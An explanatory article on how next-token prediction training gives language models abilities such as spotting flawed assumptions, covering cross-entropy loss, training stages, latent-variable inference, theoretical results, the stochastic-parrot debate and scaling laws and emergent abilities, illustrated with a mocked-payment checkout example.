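# How next-token prediction gives rise to abilities such as proposing tests and spotting flawed assumptions

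## What does a model learn to do when it predicts the next token?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build a model in several stages. In the first and longest, its only task is to predict what comes next in text from web pages, books and computer programs. Nobody marks which statements in that text are true or what a helpful answer would look like. Yet the finished models can do things that seem to have little to do with guessing the next word. They object when a question rests on a mistake, such as the idea that someone can bake a cake inside a sigh, and they suggest ways to test a piece of software.

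### The checkout example

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop tells a model that all unit tests pass with the payment service mocked, so checkout works in production, and asks whether to ship on Tuesday or Thursday.

A unit test is a short program that runs one small part of the software, such as the function that adds up a basket, and checks the result. Code that takes payments depends on another company's service, and a test that called this service could fail for reasons unrelated to the shop's own code. Programmers therefore replace the service during the test with a mock, a stand-in object that returns prepared replies. Such stand-ins are generally called "test doubles". According to Kansas State University's course text *Test Doubles*, they let a programmer isolate one part of a program and check it even while the parts it depends on are not working.

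But the prepared replies reflect what their writer believes the real service does. The programming guide *working without mocks* warns that if this belief is wrong, or the service later changes, the tests can pass while the software fails. Suppose the shop's code sends a price as 19.99, but the real service expects a whole number of cents. A mock that approves every request will approve this one. Google's *Test Doubles* therefore recommends supplementing unit tests that rely on stand-ins with larger tests that exercise the real implementation.

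The largest kind is the end-to-end test, which runs a whole system along the path a real user would take, with its real components connected. Here it would put an item in the basket, pay for it through the real payment service and check that the order arrives. (Google's *Larger Testing* uses the term a little more loosely, for tests that typically involve several real dependencies and fewer stand-ins.)

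The developer assumes that tests against a mock can show that checkout works in production. A good reply points out this flaw and proposes an end-to-end test before anyone picks a day. Checkout may work, but the developer's evidence doesn't show that it does. A poor reply accepts the assumption and recommends Thursday, giving sensible reasons about weekend staffing.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

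A language model processes text as tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary; a token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Given any stretch of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In a real model, thousands of other tokens would also have small probabilities.

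Predicting one token at a time may sound like a severe limit, as if a model could never deal with a whole argument. Probability theory shows otherwise. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the chain rule gives

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where the bar means "given". The equation is exact. A model that supplies a next-token distribution for every context therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, including every possible reply to the developer, good or poor.

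Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted. That number is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over all T positions. A probability of 1 for the correct token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "The unit tests passed but checkout failed", that each word is one token, and that a model has already read the first three words. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the last four tokens work out like this:

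| Correct next token | Probability from the model | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| passed | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| but | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| checkout | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| failed | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The four costs add up to 8.99, so the loss is 8.99 / 4, or about 2.25. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.000125, and minus the logarithm of that product is again 8.99, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of the whole text. About half of the cost comes from "checkout", which was hard to predict from the context. The last token is easier to predict, because bad news is likely after "passed but". A model whose weights captured this might give "failed" a probability of 0.50, which would lower the loss to about 2.07.

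When the same context occurs many times in the training text, a model's average loss is lowest if the probability it gives each token equals the frequency with which that token comes next. If claims like the developer's drew a reply beginning with "Great" nine times in ten and one beginning with "But" the tenth time, a model would minimize its loss by giving "Great" a probability of 0.9, however strong the objection was. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, which can affect the loss only by affecting which words people write.

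### How the weights get their values

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers modifies these vectors step by step. Each layer first passes information between positions through attention. From the vector at each position, it computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the more of the earlier position's value the layer adds to the vector at the later one. In the developer's message, the vector at "works" can thus take up information from "mocked" a few tokens before. A mask blocks attention to later positions, since otherwise the network could copy the token it is supposed to predict. The layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector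 at a position to compute one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Gradient descent improves them in small steps. The network processes a batch of text and computes the loss at every position at once, which is possible because the text supplies the correct answers. The training program then uses calculus to find, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new text. The size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate.

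The derivative of one position's loss with respect to a token's score is the probability of that token, minus one if the token is the correct one. The correct token, "failed", had a probability of 0.25, so the step pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Training repeats this step many times. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each update drew on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, about two million predictions, and the stage took 23,852 updates. No programmer writes a rule about mocks into the weights at any point. If the weights come to encode something like such a rule during pre-training, it is because it helped to predict text.

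### From prediction to reply

A model that predicts text can also write it. A program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until a special token marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin show how a task such as answering a question can be written as text for the model to continue. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", a likely next token is "Charles", and after that, "Darwin".

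The developer's question works the same way. A reply that opens with "Thursday" will probably go on to give reasons for Thursday, while one that opens with "Before you pick a day" will probably go on to state a condition. A small difference in probability at the first few tokens can therefore decide whether the reply raises an objection, and the same model may object on one run and not on the next.

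After pre-training alone, a model's likely continuation of a message may not be an answer. On a web forum, for example, the next text might be a signature or a post from another developer with the same problem. Later training stages turn a model that continues documents into one that answers people.

### The stages of training

Pre-training uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for a later family of open models from the Allen Institute. NVIDIA used 25 trillion for the model it describes in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

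Mid-training keeps the next-token loss but changes the text. The term is recent, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. *ReMiT* (2026) associates the stage with a shift from general web text to a better-quality mixture with more code, science and reasoning, and with a learning rate that falls to nearly zero. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of this kind, then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text it can handle. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training mixture. Developers still call the result a base model, meaning a model before post-training. But such a model has already been trained on material made to look like an assistant's work, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what raw web text alone can teach.

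Post-training covers the rest. In fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one of them preferred, and each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts and an automatic check scores them. Banaei and colleagues followed the official recipe for OLMo 2 1B through all of these, which makes it possible to set the stages side by side:

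| Stage | Material for OLMo 2 1B | Next-token loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Mid-training | 50 billion tokens | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 861,812 examples | Yes, but only on the assistant's tokens |
| Preference training | 371,767 pairs of answers | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 | No |

The last two stages still act on next-token probabilities, because the model has no other output, but the standard of success differs. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had no text to match. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the training step favoured those that scored better than the others in their group. If objecting to a false premise raised the score, this stage could make such objections more frequent even where the pre-training text seldom contained them. Researchers dispute how far such training adds abilities that the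 base model lacked.

Some recent recipes don't fit the table's yes-or-no division. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training on records of models using software tools. When the loss included the tools' output, such as file dumps and test logs, the later score on a benchmark of real software repairs fell by about 10 percentage points, so the recipe includes only the model's own turns in the loss. The paper suggests that predicting long, noisy output may take up capacity the model needs for its own actions.

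The prediction target can also change. In one stage of 1 trillion tokens, NVIDIA trained Lightning, the smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mainly to match the probability distribution of a larger "teacher" model. Agreement with the teacher had a weight of 0.9 in the loss, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss had a weight of 0.1. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) proposes that the model write its own continuations at selected points in the mid-training text and learn from a teacher's probabilities for each token it writes.

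### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call abilities like the developer's good reply "emergent", a word with two common senses. In the broad sense, an emergent ability is one that the training objective does not specify. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) uses the word this way for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) uses a narrower sense, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance.

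An ability that improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest would be emergent only in the broad sense. The narrow sense is more contested, because the overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the apparent jumps disappear when the abilities are scored differently.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to both uses. They would reserve the word for cases where success at a task comes with new, compressed representations inside the network. This test is stricter, and observing behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a model meets it. They also distinguish systems whose complex behaviour arises from simple parts under simple rules, as in physics, from systems that extract structure from a complex environment, and they place language models firmly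 in the second group.

That distinction makes clear that an ability can be emergent in the broad sense and still have a source, which people often miss. The loss formula contains nothing about mocks or false premises, but the training text may contain thousands of code reviews in which one programmer tells another that a mocked test proves little. If the fine-tuning examples also include a reply of this kind, the objection was an explicit target at that stage and should no longer be called emergent.

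## Why would good prediction require more than word statistics?

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. A trigram model, for example, records how often each word follows each pair of words in the training text and uses those frequencies as its probabilities. Its counts will show that "production" often follows "works in". But it uses only the previous two words, so it can't use the word "mocked" when it predicts the reply to the developer at the online shop. Counting longer stretches doesn't help much, because long stretches almost never repeat. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different contexts of 20 tokens, and even 25 trillion tokens of training text cover almost none of them.

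A model that predicts well in new contexts must therefore use something it learned from earlier ones. The argument that this includes facts behind the text, such as why a checkout failed, starts from the training loss.

### What a model can gain

Call p the distribution that produced the training text and q the model's distribution. For documents of n tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the expected loss L(q) as the sum of two parts:

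n × L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the average of −log p(x) over documents x. It measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows p exactly, and training can't change it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)). It is positive unless the model's probabilities match the true ones, in which case it is zero.

In the earlier example, where nine replies in ten begin with "Great" and the tenth with "But", the entropy of the first word is 0.325 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, so its divergence is 0.368.

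Any regularity that the model misses adds to its loss, whether it links neighbouring words or the first page of a document to the last. In that sense a language model does learn only statistics, but the statistics of whole documents depend on what happened in the world and on what the writers knew. Nobody knows the exact entropy of web text, which is the lowest average loss a model could reach, so we can't tell how much a better model could reduce a loss of 2 nats per token.

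The same quantities measure compression. An arithmetic coder uses a model's probabilities to turn text into bits, giving likely text shorter codes. The resulting file is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ q(x), so the loss is in effect the size of the file. A thousand independent replies from the example would take about 469 bits with the true frequencies and 1,000 bits with the 50–50 model. The extra 531 or so bits are the divergence, summed over the thousand replies.

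Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a network must "extract all the hidden secrets" in data to compress it really well (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, transcript edited by Alan Thompson, 2023). His example was an early OpenAI network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit came to track whether a review was positive or negative.

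A network could compress its training text without learning the text's regularities, by memorizing it instead, because the loss doesn't count the size of the weights. A large text collection limits how much the network can memorize. OLMo 2 1B has roughly a billion weights and was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 tokens per weight, so it had to reuse regularities, though this ratio doesn't show which ones.

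### Inferring an unstated cause

A latent variable is an unstated fact behind a text that helps to predict what comes next. If z stands for its possible values, probability theory gives

P(next token | context) = Σ_z P(z | context) × P(next token | z, context)

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the two factors as inferring the latent variable and then conditioning on it. The clues in the context determine the probability of each hidden cause, and the sum weights each cause's prediction by that probability.

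Suppose an incident report reads: "The unit tests passed against the mock. In production, the payment service rejected a price of 19.99. It accepted a price of 20 but charged the customer a hundredth of that. The fix was to send the price in". The next word is "cents". The shop's code sent dollars and the service expected cents, although the report hasn't yet stated this. If the fault had been different, such as a wrong currency or a wrong data format, the last sentence could have started the same way but would have ended differently.

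In an example with invented numbers, "cents" has a probability of 0.6 if the fault is a mismatch of units and 0.005 otherwise. A model that ignores the clues might give a mismatch a probability of 0.025, so its probability for "cents" would be 0.025 × 0.6 + 0.975 × 0.005, or about 0.02. If the clues are 190 times as likely under a mismatch as under the other faults, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a mismatch to 0.83 and the probability of "cents" to 0.83 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.005, or about 0.5.

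The equation for the sum is an identity, so it holds for any choice of latent variable z. A network with the right output probabilities behaves as if it had weighed the possible causes, but the identity doesn't show that the network computes the two factors separately or that anything inside it corresponds to z.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses this mixture to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". In this account, biographies in the training text share a hidden pattern (name, then nationality, then occupation), and a model that has learned to infer such patterns can infer this one from the prompt.

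The prompt differs from ordinary text, since few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove that the inference still works despite this difference. They assume that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each one, and that the language model fits this mixture exactly. If the evidence about the pattern within each example outweighs the error from the unnatural joins between examples, the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows.

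In their experiments, Xie and colleagues did not assume a perfect fit. They generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five hidden patterns and trained small networks on them. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when they trained the networks on a single pattern, so that there was nothing to infer. It also failed when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order, so exposure to varied sequences wasn't enough.

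In-context learning also failed when prompts came from five patterns absent from the training text. The networks could identify which familiar pattern a prompt came from but couldn't handle a new one. By analogy, a model might recognise mismatched units because its training text describes many such faults, yet miss a kind of fault that nobody wrote about. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) also lists as a key challenge how a model obtains the hidden concepts from its training text. Xie and colleagues assume a model that already fits the distribution, so their proof doesn't address this question.

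### What one inference is worth

In the incident report, inferring the cause cuts the loss on "cents" from −ln 0.02 = 3.91 nats to −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats. This reduction of about 3.2 nats is large for one token, but most tokens don't depend on such an inference. If one token in 10,000 does, the average loss falls by only about 0.0003 nats, which is less than 0.02% of an average loss of around 2 nats.

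The reduction in loss still matters because training repeats over many updates. An update of two million predictions, as in the re-run of OLMo 2 1B, would include about 200 tokens that the inference helps predict. Each of these tokens produces a large gradient while the model still gives the right word a probability of 0.02. Other regularities affect far more tokens and will usually dominate the early updates, so a model should learn grammar and common phrases well before it learns to diagnose payment faults.

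Some theory supports this expectation. Zhao, in *The implicit geometry of language* (2025), analysed a simplified model in which training adjusts the vectors for contexts and words directly. The analysis took a table of which words follow which contexts and used a standard decomposition to sort its patterns by strength. The model learned the stronger patterns first. In real text, coarse distinctions such as parts of speech appeared before finer categories, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss sped up the learning of their features. The analysis supports this order of learning, but it can't show that a network will ever find an inference that takes several steps, because the simplified model can't compute a context's vector from its words.

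Simple word associations may also achieve most of the reduction in loss. Suppose a model merely associates "payment", "price" and "hundredth" with "cents", and this raises the probability of "cents" from 0.02 to 0.3. The association saves 2.7 of the 3.2 nats, so working out the actual cause would save only another 0.5 nats per relevant token, or 0.00005 nats averaged over all tokens. The association would fail on a report in which the same words surround a different fault, but if such reports are rare, training would do little to correct it.

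The overall loss is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned the inference. If one model gets the diagnosis right and another doesn't, the many other differences between them could easily hide the resulting difference of 0.0003 nats.

### A theorem about whole passages

Cao and Vempala approach the problem through distinguishers, without naming any latent variable. A distinguisher is a program that reads a stretch of text plus the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if a line of arithmetic is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. If the advantage is at most ε for every distinguisher in some class, the model is ε-indistinguishable from the training text to that class.

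In their theorem, both the language model and the distinguisher are recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and update an internal state. For any window length k, any ε and any limits on the distinguisher's size and running time, minimizing the next-token loss produces an ε-indistinguishable model. Trying two suitably chosen model sizes is enough with a probability of at least 0.9. The required model size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the largest allowed size of the distinguisher, and doesn't depend on document length.

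The proof turns every successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, one can reduce the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token by lowering the probability of the continuations it flags. Cao and Vempala show how to build the improved model as a recurrent network only slightly larger than the old one. So if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by more than ε²/(4k), no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε. Reductions larger than that can't continue forever as networks grow, because the loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero. At most sizes, then, no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε against the best network of that size, even if nobody has found a distinguisher or knows what it would check.

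This gives some precision to the idea that next-token training can produce coherence over longer stretches. If a small network can recognise correct derivations, then a large enough model with minimal loss will write correct derivations nearly as often as the training text does. This holds even if the model's loss remains well above the entropy of the text.

But the guaranteed reduction in loss is small here too. With an advantage of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, it is 0.00025 nats per token, about the same as for the inference about cents. Because the advantage is an average over positions, a small advantage also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that goes wrong only in situations like the developer's, at one position in 10,000, gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most 0.0001. Excluding that failure requires an ε below 0.0001, which makes the factor 1/ε⁴ in the size bound exceed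 10¹⁶. The bound is an upper limit, so a much smaller network may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The theorem also doesn't cover transformers. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest expected loss at a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text would be needed. The model's running time can also grow exponentially. They give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can check proposed factors quickly, but for large enough numbers no known method finds them in a reasonable time, so a model with limited computation per token will fail however it is trained. Finally, success in the theorem, as with the loss, means resembling the training text, including its mistakes.

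### A theorem about hidden concepts

Matching the text from outside is compatible with many kinds of machinery inside. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what the model's internal vectors must contain if its predictions are right. In their setting, a set of discrete hidden concepts c generates both the context x and the next token. Let f(x) be the vector from which the model computes its final scores, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the possible combinations of concepts. Their result is

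f(x) ≈ A × [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The model's vector is thus approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the hidden concepts, given the context. If this holds, a simple linear classifier can read a concept from the vector, and adding the right vector to f(x) can change the concept's apparent value.

The result requires that the model's predictions equal the true distribution, that the context and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that the vectors for different output tokens vary enough. It also requires limits on how much the probabilities of the concepts shift from one next token to another. The setting assumes that the next token is independent of the context once the concepts are known. In ordinary text, the next token often depends on the exact words before it, as when a writer repeats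 a surname, so the "concepts" would have to include a lot of wording.

The ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear transformation invertible, which would let one recover every concept probability from the vector. The full paper's abstract omits the word, and the transformation can't be invertible in general, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the number of entries in a typical model's vector.

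Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on real models. They took 27 pairs that differ in a single two-valued concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. For each concept, they computed the difference between the model's vectors and trained a linear classifier, then checked whether the classifier aligned with its own concept's difference and not with the others. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, the classifiers largely did. This result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the differences and the classifiers came from the same pairs, so some alignment was likely anyway, and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. Such pairs also don't show that a model represents something like the cause of a failed payment. Experiments on internal features are a better way to test that.

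### The detective, the octopus and the parrot

Sutskever gave his best-known, informal version of the argument in the same conversation with Huang, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked listeners to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, where the text stops on the last page just as the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word well, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever concluded that better prediction of the next word brings more understanding. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying in the talk that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

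The detective-novel example is well chosen, since word counts alone would hardly identify the culprit, but the reward for predicting the name is tiny. If there are six suspects, raising the probability of the right name from 1/6 to 0.9 reduces the loss by about 1.7 nats, once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A model can get part of that gain by favouring the least suspicious character, or by remembering a review that gave away the ending. The example therefore shows that understanding would help prediction, but not that a model which predicts text well on average does so by understanding.

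Sutskever's statements vary on how closely prediction and understanding are linked. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he equated good prediction with understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He was more practical in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), where he said that understanding is hard to define for a network but prediction error is easy to measure and reduce, so prediction is "the way you operationalize understanding". On that reading, prediction is a measurable substitute for understanding, and how good a substitute it is remains to be tested.

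Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rejected the stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that nobody can learn this relation from form alone.

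That argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and one can be true without the other. The octopus fails partly because the two people whose messages it learned from never discussed bears. Web text contains a great deal about bears and sticks, and current chatbots readily answer questions of this kind. Their success counts against any general forecast that a system trained on text will give useless advice, but not against the claim about meaning, because a defender can reply that the chatbot's "stick" still refers to nothing.

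Sutskever argued that information about the world leaks into text. He pointed out that networks trained only on text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. Such a network has learned how colours relate to each other, but perhaps nothing about how red looks. Relations between concepts may also be enough to diagnose the problem in the incident report. A model can infer a unit mismatch if its internal state has the right connections to "19.99", "hundredth" and "cents", even if it has no connection to coins. Whether this counts as understanding depends on the definition, which doesn't change the diagnosis the shop's developer gets.

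*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using information about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". This is a fair description of the training signal, but it limits what the signal can produce only if information about how words combine stays shallow. The decomposition of the loss doesn't support that premise, because hidden causes also affect how words combine. The journalist Kelsey Piper also argues that the label "stochastic parrot" fits pre-training at most, because developers later train models to prefer accurate answers.

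The parrot view remains a plausible hypothesis about particular successes. In an example that Walid Saba discussed in 2023, a text calls a wet newspaper that fell off a table "my favorite newspaper" and then says that the newspaper fired its editor. GPT-4 agreed that the wet newspaper could replace the favorite one in the second sentence, although a wet sheet of paper can't fire anyone. One mistake by a 2023 model proves little about current systems, but it illustrates how a model can use a phrase fluently without keeping track of the kind of thing it refers to.

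### From the best predictor to a trained one

The arguments that good prediction requires inference all apply to a model at or near some optimum. A perfect predictor of incident reports would use every clue to the cause, because ignoring one would make its predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. But a trained model has finite weights, learns from a finite sample of text and improves step by step, so it can settle on an association that works most of the time.

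The divergence also weights errors by how often each context occurs in the training text. A model can therefore come very close to the optimum overall and still predict badly in contexts that are rare in that text, and a user's request may well be one of them. Sutskever pointed to this kind of weakness in a later interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

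The artificial documents of Xie and colleagues allow a direct comparison of loss and ability. These are their results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples:

| Network | Loss on unseen documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.35 | 95.8% |

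The large drop in loss from 4 to 12 layers came with a large gain in accuracy, as the theory suggests. The two larger transformers had the same loss but somewhat different accuracies, though the margins of error overlap. The difference is clearer with the LSTM, which had slightly worse loss than those two but inferred the hidden pattern far more reliably, perhaps because its step-by-step design resembles the process that generated the documents. The networks had the same objective and the same kind of text, so the difference must come from what each network learned in order to predict that text.

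## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability, as Xie and colleagues' LSTM showed. The loss of large language models falls steadily as developers add weights and text, but scores on some tasks have stayed at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then risen steeply. If that rise is real, nobody could have predicted from smaller models that never objected to the checkout plan that a larger one would.

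### The smooth curve

The best-known formula for the fall in loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that accompanied it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, so it estimates the entropy of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found the precise constants in comments that Hoffmann's team had left in the paper's source files:

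L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or 1.92 nats per token. For Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and 325 billion training tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.22, or 1.96. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models took nearly the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss because it trained on four times as much text. The predicted loss falls smoothly as N and D grow, without jumps, and doubling both from Chinchilla's values would lower it by only about 0.04 nats, for four times the computation.

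For a fixed budget C of operations, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that α and β are roughly equal, so the exponent is about one half, and weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. Chinchilla used about 19 tokens per weight. OLMo 2 1B used about 4,000, which is reasonable for a model that many people will run, because the formula counts the operations used in training but not those used to run the model.

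Later work has kept the rule but made its numbers less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points and got significantly different values for E and β. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the training runs from the published graph and found a confidence interval for the exponent more than forty times as wide as the original, though still centred on about 0.5. The best model size also depends on the text. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the best size for Gopher's training compute is 40 billion weights on one web collection and 73 billion on another. The same paper's fit to the second collection gives an E of about 1.87, so E describes a particular body of text and is a poor guide to language in general. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic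 System* (2026) found that the formula extrapolates poorly to larger runs, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. So the curve is smooth, but its exact path is harder to predict than people assumed in 2022.

### The jumps

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which scores did not improve steadily as the loss fell. On a test of short sums and products, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

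In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at every size, and its developers suspected that the cause was the architecture or the training objective, next-token prediction. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later scored above chance using the same objective and no major change in architecture.

However, the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. The graphs also have few points. The Chinchilla family had one model with 7 billion weights and the next with 70 billion, so what looks like a steep rise between them could be a gradual improvement across the sizes in between.

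### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that smooth improvement can look like a jump because of how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only when every token is right, the expected score is roughly p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

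| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the probability per token rises by less than a quarter, while the score rises more than eightfold. At probabilities lower than the first row's, the score is close to zero. A model with p = 0.5 would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test, and a reader would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

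The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. In a sum, for instance, one digit may require a carry that the others don't, and the score then depends mostly on whether the model gets that digit right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, GPT-3 models showed jumps with size when only fully correct answers counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models produced fully correct answers at a rate above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. LaMDA's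 jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the model's probabilities.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among small LaMDA models that scored near chance. They still called the abilities emergent because the loss didn't let them predict at what size the scores would rise.

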